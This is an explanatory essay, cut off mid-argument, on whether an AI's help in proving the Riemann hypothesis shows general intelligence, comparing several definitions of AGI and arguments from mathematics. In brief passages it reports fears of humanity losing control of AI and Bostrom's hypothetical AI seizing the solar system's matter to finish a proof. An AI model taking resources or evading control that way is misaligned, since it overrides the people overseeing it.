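# Whether an AI's success in mathematics shows general intelligence

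## Why mathematical success is disputed as evidence of intelligence

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians widely considered the most important unsolved problem in their field. NDTV (2026) reported that the entrepreneur Elon Musk took the proof to show that superintelligence (ability far above the best humans in nearly every field) had arrived. The newsletter Understanding AI raised the opposite view as a serious possibility: Claude is a specialised tool, and the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

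Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which have no factors except one and themselves, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 among the first hundred whole numbers but only 168 among the first thousand. Their positions look haphazard, but mathematicians can predict roughly how many there are up to any given number. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that, according to the hypothesis, the true count never differs too much from that prediction.

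By November AI had already helped to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis caused more argument, partly because people had singled out the problem beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called it the obvious canary in the coal mine. The proof also came earlier than forecast. According to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecasting site Metaculus still pointed to about 2035 just before the announcement. A miss of that size shows that forecasters were badly wrong about AI in mathematics, but the two camps disagree about whether forecasters were equally wrong about AI in everything else.

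### What a program can check

Mathematics is a formal domain, a field with explicit rules that a person or program can use to check an answer. Chess is another, since its rules determine whether a position is checkmate. Programming puzzles are also formal domains, because a tester runs the submitted program on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

Checking a mathematical result means checking its proof, a chain of statements that ends in the theorem. Each statement must follow logically from definitions, axioms (the agreed starting assumptions) or earlier statements in the chain. An introductory text on Lean, a program for checking proofs, gives the example that if n is an even number, then m × n is even for any whole number m. The proof fits on one line in Lean. Since n is even, n = 2 × k for some whole number k. So m × n = m × (2 × k), which can be reordered as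 2 × (m × k). This is twice a whole number, so it is even. Each step either applies the definition of "even" or uses a permitted rearrangement, so a program can check the steps without any information about what even numbers are useful for.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. A large outer layer translates the shorthand that a person or an AI model writes into a minimal logical language, and a small core, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing its business. Kernels can have bugs, so programmers have written versions in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points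 out that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

The kernel checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but it cannot check that this statement is the intended one, so a person still has to do that. If someone mistyped the definition of "even", for example, the kernel could accept a valid proof of a different statement.

A program can confirm that the instalments in a contract add up to the agreed price. But whether the contract is fair depends on what each side knew, what else each could have done, and what people owe one another when they bargain. Two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the answer. A program could apply a rule, for instance that a contract is fair when both sides gain equally, but people would then disagree about whether the rule is right.

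Programs can check some things outside mathematics, but not everything mathematicians care about. According to the manual for Lean, people can also use it to verify that a piece of hardware, a program or a network protocol meets its specification, provided they first describe it in mathematical terms. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, observes that a journal judges both whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean can't help judge whether it is interesting.

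Unlike Lean, Claude is a language model, a neural network (roughly, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts during training) that learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It works statistically, and its answers can be fluent but wrong. Combining the two programs is powerful because the model may produce thousands of flawed arguments on the way to a proof, but Lean accepts only valid ones. This is why, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains, a mathematician can trust a result that a model helped to produce. That trust applies to the proof and not to the model, because no proof checker verifies the same model's judgment that, for example, a contract is fair.

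Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark in this dispute is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition of fifteen problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking requires no judgement. A benchmark stops being useful once the best systems all score near the top, and Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* gives this saturation as one reason for Silicon Valley's sudden preoccupation with the Riemann hypothesis. This famous open problem is harder than a school competition, but it is an awkward measure of intelligence because it is a single problem that nobody chose to represent human abilities in general.

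### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the public argument about the proof treats three questions as one: whether the mathematics is correct, whether the system is generally intelligent, and whether it is dangerous. Each requires different evidence, and answering one often does not help answer the others.

The mathematics is correct. A day after the announcement, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. They explained in a statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full, that experts had vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis and that several independent checkers had accepted the proof. But a successful run of Lean shows only that the proof is correct. Someone who works through an ordinary paper line by line should also finish with a deep understanding of why the result is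 true, as Kontorovich told Golden (2026) in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the verification, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but do not know what the proof is.

People argue over even this settled question as a proxy for the other two. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, reports that a self-described physics graduate student claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a potentially fatal flaw. She persisted after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof, and her claims spread among people who believe that AI companies constantly exaggerate what their models can do. The claims' appeal is understandable, since a botched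 proof would have badly embarrassed Anthropic. But it would have been poor evidence about AI in general, because AI had helped to prove many other theorems by then. The opposite mistake, at least as tempting, is to treat the certification as evidence of what else Claude can do, when the checkers certified only a theorem.

Evidence of general intelligence has to come from outside mathematics. General intelligence requires at least the ability to do many different kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though researchers define it differently and, as NDTV notes, have not agreed on a threshold. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk by pointing to driving and robotics, where he thinks machines still lag behind teenagers and children. Understanding AI raised the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Even if particular examples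 are disputed, failures of this kind are relevant to general intelligence in a way that rechecking a proof is not.

A system's danger depends on more than its overall intelligence, though people often treat it as a matter of intelligence alone. A system that could only find flaws in widely used software would be narrow but very dangerous, and one with broad abilities might do little harm if people tightly controlled what it could act on. Yudkowsky's warning does not depend on general intelligence either. In the post that thezvi quotes, he expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. A system could fit that description and still be very bad at judging contracts.

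Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, is similarly alarmed, but his argument has more steps. He argues that the proof puts AI beyond the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field, and he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of something so much more capable than people are. A critic could object that success in mathematics doesn't carry over to nearly every other field, but this objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, whose claim is only about testable tasks.

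### From a familiar case to an unfamiliar system

No one can test a new system on every task, so people reason about it from something they know better. In the dispute over the proof, they have reasoned from performance in one field, from an analogy and from a story.

Wang and LeCun both reason from performance, Wang from a success and LeCun from failures. Employers do much the same when they hire a mathematics graduate for a job that involves no mathematics. The inference has some support in people, because psychologists have tested a great many of them and found that those who do well at one intellectual task tend to do better than average at others. A language model acquires its skills by a different route, so researchers would need to test whether its skills are correlated in the same way.

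Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the worry is that the same process could enrich it further. The analogy assumes that AI development is similar, in that the process that produced the proof could go on to produce something deadly.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that Eugenia Cheng, also a mathematician, thinks the proof has as much to do with mathematics as a helicopter flight to the top of Everest has to do with mountaineering. Yates suggests that mathematics has had its "Move 37", a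 reference to a celebrated move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Strogatz's comparison is about how a person and a machine shared the work, and Cheng's is about what counts as doing mathematics. Neither bears on whether Claude could do well at unrelated tasks. AlphaGo played only Go, so even if that comparison is apt, it gives no reason to expect more than exceptional ability in one field.

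Stories have been part of this dispute from the beginning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to do so. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without converting the solar system. This hardly refutes Bostrom, who was describing a hypothetical case, not forecasting how the proof would come about. The proof also doesn't make the rest of his scenario any likelier merely because both involve the same theorem.

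Thezvi reprints a short piece of fiction by someone writing under the name Myk. Myk wrote it on 20 July 2026 and dated the fall of the Riemann hypothesis to 21 November 2026, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the real proof. The fictional proof fits in a tweet, while the real one runs to 17 million lines of code. In the story, Gödel also falls in February 2027, apparently a reference to theorems on the limits of proof that have stood since 1931. The correct date may earn Myk some credit as a forecaster of mathematics, but treating the story's later events as observations would mean relying on fictional evidence.

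Several steps should come before a verdict on what the proof shows about general intelligence. The first is to define the term, since otherwise each side can change the definition after the fact. The second is to set out the argument from mathematics step by step. The third is to establish the relevant facts: what Claude contributed and what Alpöge did, how training produced the skill, whether training on mathematics improves other abilities, whether high scores in mathematics go with high scores elsewhere, and how AI systems perform on tasks unrelated to mathematics. The last is to test analogies and stories separately, because people often use them where such facts are missing.

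## Fixing what general intelligence means before judging

Two people can agree about everything Claude can do and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they mean different things by the phrase. Legg and Hutter (2007) collected some 70 definitions before arriving at their own in *Universal Intelligence*. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, ought to mean a machine with general intelligence, but Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that people often use it as shorthand for any highly capable AI.

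Four definitions cover most of what people mean by general intelligence. They are based on how many kinds of things a system can do, how efficiently it learns new ones, how well it would do on average across all environments a computer could simulate, and whether it could replace people in most paid work. How strongly a mathematical breakthrough suggests general intelligence depends on which definition is used.

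### Breadth of ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results by finding which abilities tend to vary together from person to person. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, weighted them equally, and adapted human tests to measure them. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. They scored OpenAI's language models GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

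| Ability (10% each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, working out what others believe, planning, adapting to feedback | 0% | 7% |
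| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
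| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The mathematics tests stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher on them. That is reasonable, since well-educated adults don't prove famous conjectures either. The scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only these two models, so newer ones may not score zero for memory storage.

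The total depends on debatable choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory without AI in mind, but the people scoring the AI decided how to adapt and weight the tests. Adding up the scores is another debatable choice, since it lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several ways of averaging, on the grounds that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually causes a person serious difficulty overall. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero.

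*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) gives another reason to distrust an average. Two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Burnell and colleagues, in work done at Google DeepMind, therefore propose a profile of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report what share of a representative sample of adults the system outperforms. If it lagged behind people in even one, they would conclude that it could not match the generality of human intelligence, however well it did in mathematics.

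An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, Levels of AGI, separates depth, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from breadth, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means outperforming everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and the general-purpose systems of around 2024 were "Emerging AGI", which is below Competent.

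The Riemann proof is evidence of enormous depth in one field, and the scheme lets us say so without implying anything about breadth. But it allows only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and distinguish five degrees. Their objection matters here because an AI that excelled at all tasks whose results a program can check, and at little else, would fit neither label well.

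### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. He thinks we should measure this efficiency rather than a list of skills, however long. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for equally long, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

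Chollet's reason is that developers can raise a program's skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast table of video game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one in the table. With enough entries it would play superbly, but it would need a new table to play a different game. A real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably defeated it.

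Chollet argues that people think a chess champion is clever because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays brilliantly must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. A machine may play well without such an ability. In the 1970s, many people thought that chess required the full range of rational thought. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program and very little that applied beyond similar board games.

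On this view, the Riemann proof is hard to interpret without knowing what went into it. Developers can train a great deal of mathematical skill into a model, because a proof checker can mark any amount of practice. But the training data couldn't have included a proof, since nobody had one. So the result shows that Claude can go beyond the mathematics it has seen, but not how efficiently it learned to do this or whether it could learn an unrelated skill as well.

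*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Four academics whose argument comes up below reply more bluntly that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true, but Chollet never denied that their skill is equal. An employer who only wants a chess player can ignore how long the learning took, but one who plans to move the player to another job next year should care about it a lot.

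### Average performance in all computable environments

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment, such as a game or a maze, sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. They turn this into a formula:

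Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
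- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum Σ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

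Deep Blue scores very badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns little in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, since that program picks up simple patterns almost anywhere. Research mathematics is also complex, so excelling at it adds very little to an AI's total score unless the same ability earns rewards in many other environments.

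Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also depend, roughly speaking, on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would score very highly, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The formula is still useful because it shows precisely why great depth in one complex field need not amount to much general intelligence.

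### Replacing people in most paid work

Others would call an AI generally intelligent once it could replace people in most paid work. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI, set a similar standard in 1997. According to Burnell and colleagues, he wanted systems that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

This definition is attractive because economists can look for the effects. But whether an AI replaces a worker also depends on its price, the law, whether customers trust it and often whether it has a body. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave all this out. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation.

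General intelligence and the ability to replace most workers do not always go together. A bright twelve-year-old has general intelligence but could replace hardly anyone at work. A thousand specialised programs might together replace most workers, although none could do another's job, so a definition based on replacing workers makes sense only if it applies to a single system. Success in mathematics is little evidence that a system meets this definition, because few people earn their living by proving theorems, and most of those who do also teach, supervise students and decide which problems are worth working on.

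### A machine that only proves theorems

Suppose someone builds a machine that proves any provable theorem and does nothing else. This is easy if there is no time limit. A short program can generate every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and have a proof checker test each one. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, though for most interesting theorems that would take impractically long. Legg and Hutter make the more general point that trying a vast number of possible solutions may work in the very long run without much intelligence. So suppose also that the machine is fast, and returns a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours.

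Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the machine could get 10% for mathematics and 2% for deduction. It might get another 1% for planning, because someone could restate their sample question, about fitting three cities into a 14-day trip, as a theorem. That makes 13%, less than half of GPT-4's score. The machine would get even that only if an examiner translated every question into formal language, because it can't read. In the Levels of AGI scheme, it would be a superhuman narrow AI.

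By Chollet's definition, the machine would be intelligent over the range of mathematical tasks if it could master a new branch of mathematics after little practice. But it would have almost no intelligence over the range of tasks that people learn, because it never acquires any skill outside mathematics.

The machine would do no better by Legg and Hutter's formula. One of their simple environments rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down", and the machine would never learn to do this. As for paid work, it would change the jobs of mathematicians and of engineers who prove that software meets its specification, but it couldn't do a receptionist's job.

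So even perfect mathematical ability is not enough for general intelligence under any of the four definitions, and a single proof shows much less than that. Unlike this machine, Claude also writes, programs and answers questions. But anyone who infers general intelligence from the proof itself is assuming that mathematical ability comes with other abilities, and that assumption needs an argument.

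### Changing the definition after the result

The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that the computer wasn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they often regard it as just computation.

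Less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replies that mathematical problems take years to acquire that much prestige, and that the best AI models have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. AI could hardly have passed his colleague's test yet, however creative it was. A fairer test would be whether mathematicians today find an AI's new questions worth pursuing.

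Dropping a test after a machine passes it is not always cheating. Chollet thinks complaints about the AI effect often confuse the intelligence of the people who built a chess program with the program itself. Some people had predicted that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue proved them wrong. They could then stop using chess as a test without changing what they meant by intelligence.

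One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether the definition stayed the same and only the test changed. Dates also help. Chollet published his definition seven years before the Riemann proof, so he can't have invented it to explain the proof away. Someone who said in 2025 that such a proof would show general intelligence, and now says it doesn't, should be able to explain what they have since learned about how AI does mathematics.

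### Definitions that are too easy to meet

A definition can also be so loose that almost any success satisfies it. In early 2026 the investment firm Sequoia proposed that "AGI is the ability to figure things out", while conceding that this would not settle any philosophical debates. Briggs objects in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that even a straight line drawn through data points can "figure out" a value for an input that wasn't in the data. Sequoia clearly meant more than that, including background knowledge, reasoning and repeated attempts. But unless the definition requires a minimum range of things to figure out, a machine that only proves theorems would satisfy it.

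In a *Nature* comment that February, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case that AI already has human-level intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and required both breadth across fields and strong performance within them. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that any exact threshold is arbitrary but some cases are clear. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman ability to calculate.

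The academics weigh the evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle requires expert performance in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They held that the best language models had reached the lower two, and that this was enough for general intelligence, since few humans reach the third. The Riemann proof is arguably evidence for the third tier, but it adds depth to their case without adding the breadth that separates a person from a calculator.

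The academics' best point is that a definition should not hold machines to a higher standard than people. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition on which an AGI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which no human can do. But the academics' own standard seems to shift. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that some of those tasks require a body, they call the objection an anthropocentric bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, argues that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

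The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accusing the four of making no serious attempt to say what it would be for AI to have intelligence. He quotes their definition but thinks it breaks three rules of definition. It is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it, much as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellowish metal. And it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as ability in mathematics and language, without saying what intelligence is. Feser takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

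The charge of circularity is the weakest of these. The academics name the fields they mean, and anyone can test a system in those fields without first settling what "cognitive" means. The other two charges depend on whether performance can ever establish intelligence. Feser thinks a computer's performance can't, because computers respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. On his view, better performance is only a better simulation, just as a stage magician gets no closer to real magic by improving his tricks. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which looks very much like logical reasoning, could not count as evidence of intelligence, and neither could success at planning a wedding. One of his readers asked whether there is any behaviour he thinks computers will never manage. Unless he names one, his view makes no difference to what anyone should expect AI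 to do, though it may be right as philosophy.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a narrower objection on Daily Nous: in principle, a large enough look-up table could give good answers to any typed questions, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to take into account that we also know a human brain produced the answer. This is close to Chollet's point about chess, and it is a reason to find out how a machine got its results before drawing conclusions from them.

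A sensible definition of general intelligence for judging Claude is the ability to do many different kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a well-educated adult. A calculator or a machine that only proves theorems doesn't meet this definition, but an AI could. Feser would reject the definition because it leaves open whether such an AI would understand anything. People who share his view should say in advance that no mathematical proof by an AI could change their minds.

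## Setting out the argument from mathematics to general intelligence

Those who see the Riemann proof as a sign of general intelligence think that the ability to prove theorems and general intelligence go together, though nobody in the dispute thinks they are the same thing. They give different reasons. Two OpenAI researchers point to what finding a proof requires, and Wang points to how hard this one was to find. Years before the proof, the computer scientist Christian Szegedy argued that reasoning about anything precise is mathematics. By contrast, an older philosophical argument holds that humans have a mathematical insight that no computer has.

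### What a proof demands

Sebastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu are former professors who now work at OpenAI. In a 2026 podcast, OpenAI's *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, Bubeck gave a reason to expect skill in mathematics to carry over to other fields. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Solving a hard mathematical problem takes long reasoning, in which a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result.
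2. So a system that solves such problems can reason consistently for a long time and correct its own mistakes.
3. Hard thinking in every field needs these abilities.
4. So a system that solves such problems has what hard thinking in every field needs.

Bubeck is right about mistakes, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each step of a proof has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. A proof of 100 steps will then be flawless about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Completing a long proof therefore requires either extreme reliability or some way of catching errors.

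Something other than the AI system may catch its mistakes. Ryu described using ChatGPT to resolve a question, open for 42 years, about whether a well-known optimisation method always converges to an answer. It took him twelve hours over three days, after more than 40 hours of failure without AI. Ryu corrected the model's mistakes and steered it towards approaches he thought were new. So the result shows that Ryu and the model together could keep a long argument correct. The proof checker Lean can do part of Ryu's job. A system that relies on such a checker may be quite bad at noticing its own mistakes, and would struggle in a field that has no checker.

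Hard thinking outside mathematics is often structured differently, too. A proof is like a chain, because it fails if any one step fails. In 1868 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recommended that philosophers reason more in the manner of a cable, whose fibres can each be weak as long as they are numerous and closely connected. A historian who dates a letter from the handwriting, the watermark, the postage and a remark about the weather can misread the remark and still get the year right. The historian's main problem is judging how much weight to give each clue, and writing proofs gives little practice in that.

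The biggest gap in the argument is that an ability can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient for it. Every surgeon needs steady hands, for example, but also needs other skills. Similarly, a system might reason consistently for a week from a false report that a sensible person would have phoned someone to check.

Bubeck is more careful than the four lines above. He says that OpenAI is "hoping" that the ability will generalise, and compares this with the reason for teaching mathematics to people. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* describes the aim as carrying the ability over to fields such as biology and materials science. This is a testable hypothesis about training, and Ryu's memories give it slight support. He says that in early 2025 models could not split the costs of a camping trip among three friends or find a good time for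 a call between Korea, Paris and California. He says things then changed suddenly, and models were soon solving olympiad problems. But both chores are small mathematical problems, so they provide little evidence that the ability will carry over to biology.

Bubeck also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what proofs require. He says that OpenAI's training techniques are general, that he fully expects similar progress in all the sciences, and that mathematics is where progress is easiest to see. He may well be right, but the evidence will come from progress in those other sciences, and the Riemann proof is only a reason to look for it.

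### How hard the problem was

Wang's argument is bolder, since it does not depend on what kind of thinking a proof involves. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* dates his post to 22 November, two days after the announcement. His reasoning, as Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reports it, comes to this:

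1. Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes more raw intelligence than the hardest problems in nearly every other field.
2. A system with enough raw intelligence for one problem has enough for any problem that takes less.
3. So AI has enough raw intelligence for nearly every field, and lacks only local know-how, "plumbing" and experiments.

As a precedent, Wang cites OpenAI's model o3, which began to ace the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in December 2024. He thinks the exam's hardest problems take more sheer intellect than everyday engineering or business tasks, yet models still couldn't do most of those tasks. Over the next two years, researchers supplied the missing knowledge and made models better at acting on their own, and AI came close to solving coding. Hindustan Times quotes Wang as saying that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

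This is a serious reason not to dismiss o3's results as a stunt. But Wang sees the great gains in coding and cybersecurity, where a program can often check whether an attempt worked. His precedent therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about testable tasks at least as well as it supports a claim about nearly every field.

Wang also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Almost no one can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but a cheap calculator does it at once. Conversely, some things that small children do easily are very hard to get a machine to do, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

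The two scales differ even within mathematics. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel interviews the maker of the mathematics videos 3Blue1Brown, who recalls how AI did at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved the geometry problem in nineteen seconds by brute force, but struggled with two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and so missed a gold medal. Three years before this interview, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold wouldn't be AGI, given how hard the problems are. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now calls that answer wise and correct. Wang also infers general intelligence from success on a hard problem, though his problem is much harder. The inference may hold this time, but Wang needs to explain why it failed before.

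Sanderson thinks that the significance of a Riemann proof would depend on how it works. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once described a formula connected with the hypothesis to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from the study of atomic nuclei. A model that is expert in both subjects might spot such a link without a chance conversation. Sanderson thinks office work requires very different skills, since an AI that edits poorly does not do so because it missed a link between two sciences. A proof that required a whole new body of theory would instead show an ability to find the right new ideas. In the announcement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge says the argument descends from an older one by the mathematician Stepanov and describes combining two quite different ideas. That sounds more like a link than a new body of theory, though mathematicians have not yet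 fully understood the proof.

The number theorist Andrew Granville calls mathematics easy for AI. He says in BNT's *Изкуственият интелект овладя математиката* that its goal is clear and people can specify it to a computer, whereas nobody can say exactly what the goal is when they ask for a beautiful poem. A clear goal also makes a skill easier to train. If Granville is right, the Riemann hypothesis could be one of the hardest problems for humans without being close to the hardest for machines.

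Wang treats the know-how he thinks AI lacks as a detail to fill in later, but Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to pick up unfamiliar know-how quickly. "Raw intelligence" could also come to mean whatever AI already has, with every failure put down to missing know-how. Wang could avoid this by saying in advance how to recognize a mere lack of know-how. For instance, the lack should disappear soon after someone gives the system the relevant documents and tools. A system that still fails after months of such help probably lacks something else.

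Wang's most quoted comparison also poses a problem for his argument. He says many physicists would agree that the discovery of the atomic bomb is a homework problem next to the Riemann hypothesis. Even if they would, the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom were building and running factories. If the physics was easy by comparison, then most of what was needed to turn it into a bomb was know-how, plumbing and experiments.

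When OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids in September, Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* quoted a guess by Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, that a model capable of this would be capable of lots of other things. This conclusion is weaker than a claim of general intelligence, so it is easier to defend, and it seems right. But the other things could all be in mathematics and programming.

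### Turning all reasoning into mathematics

Perhaps it doesn't matter if AI's abilities stop at the edge of mathematics, because mathematics has no edge. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a system for autoformalisation, which means translating ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a program can check. Szegedy had set out the wider argument in a draft of July 2019:

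1. Anything that people can specify precisely is mathematics, so reasoning about it is mathematical reasoning.
2. A system that learns to formalise and to prove at the same time could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics.
3. Every science becomes such an area once somebody formalises it precisely.
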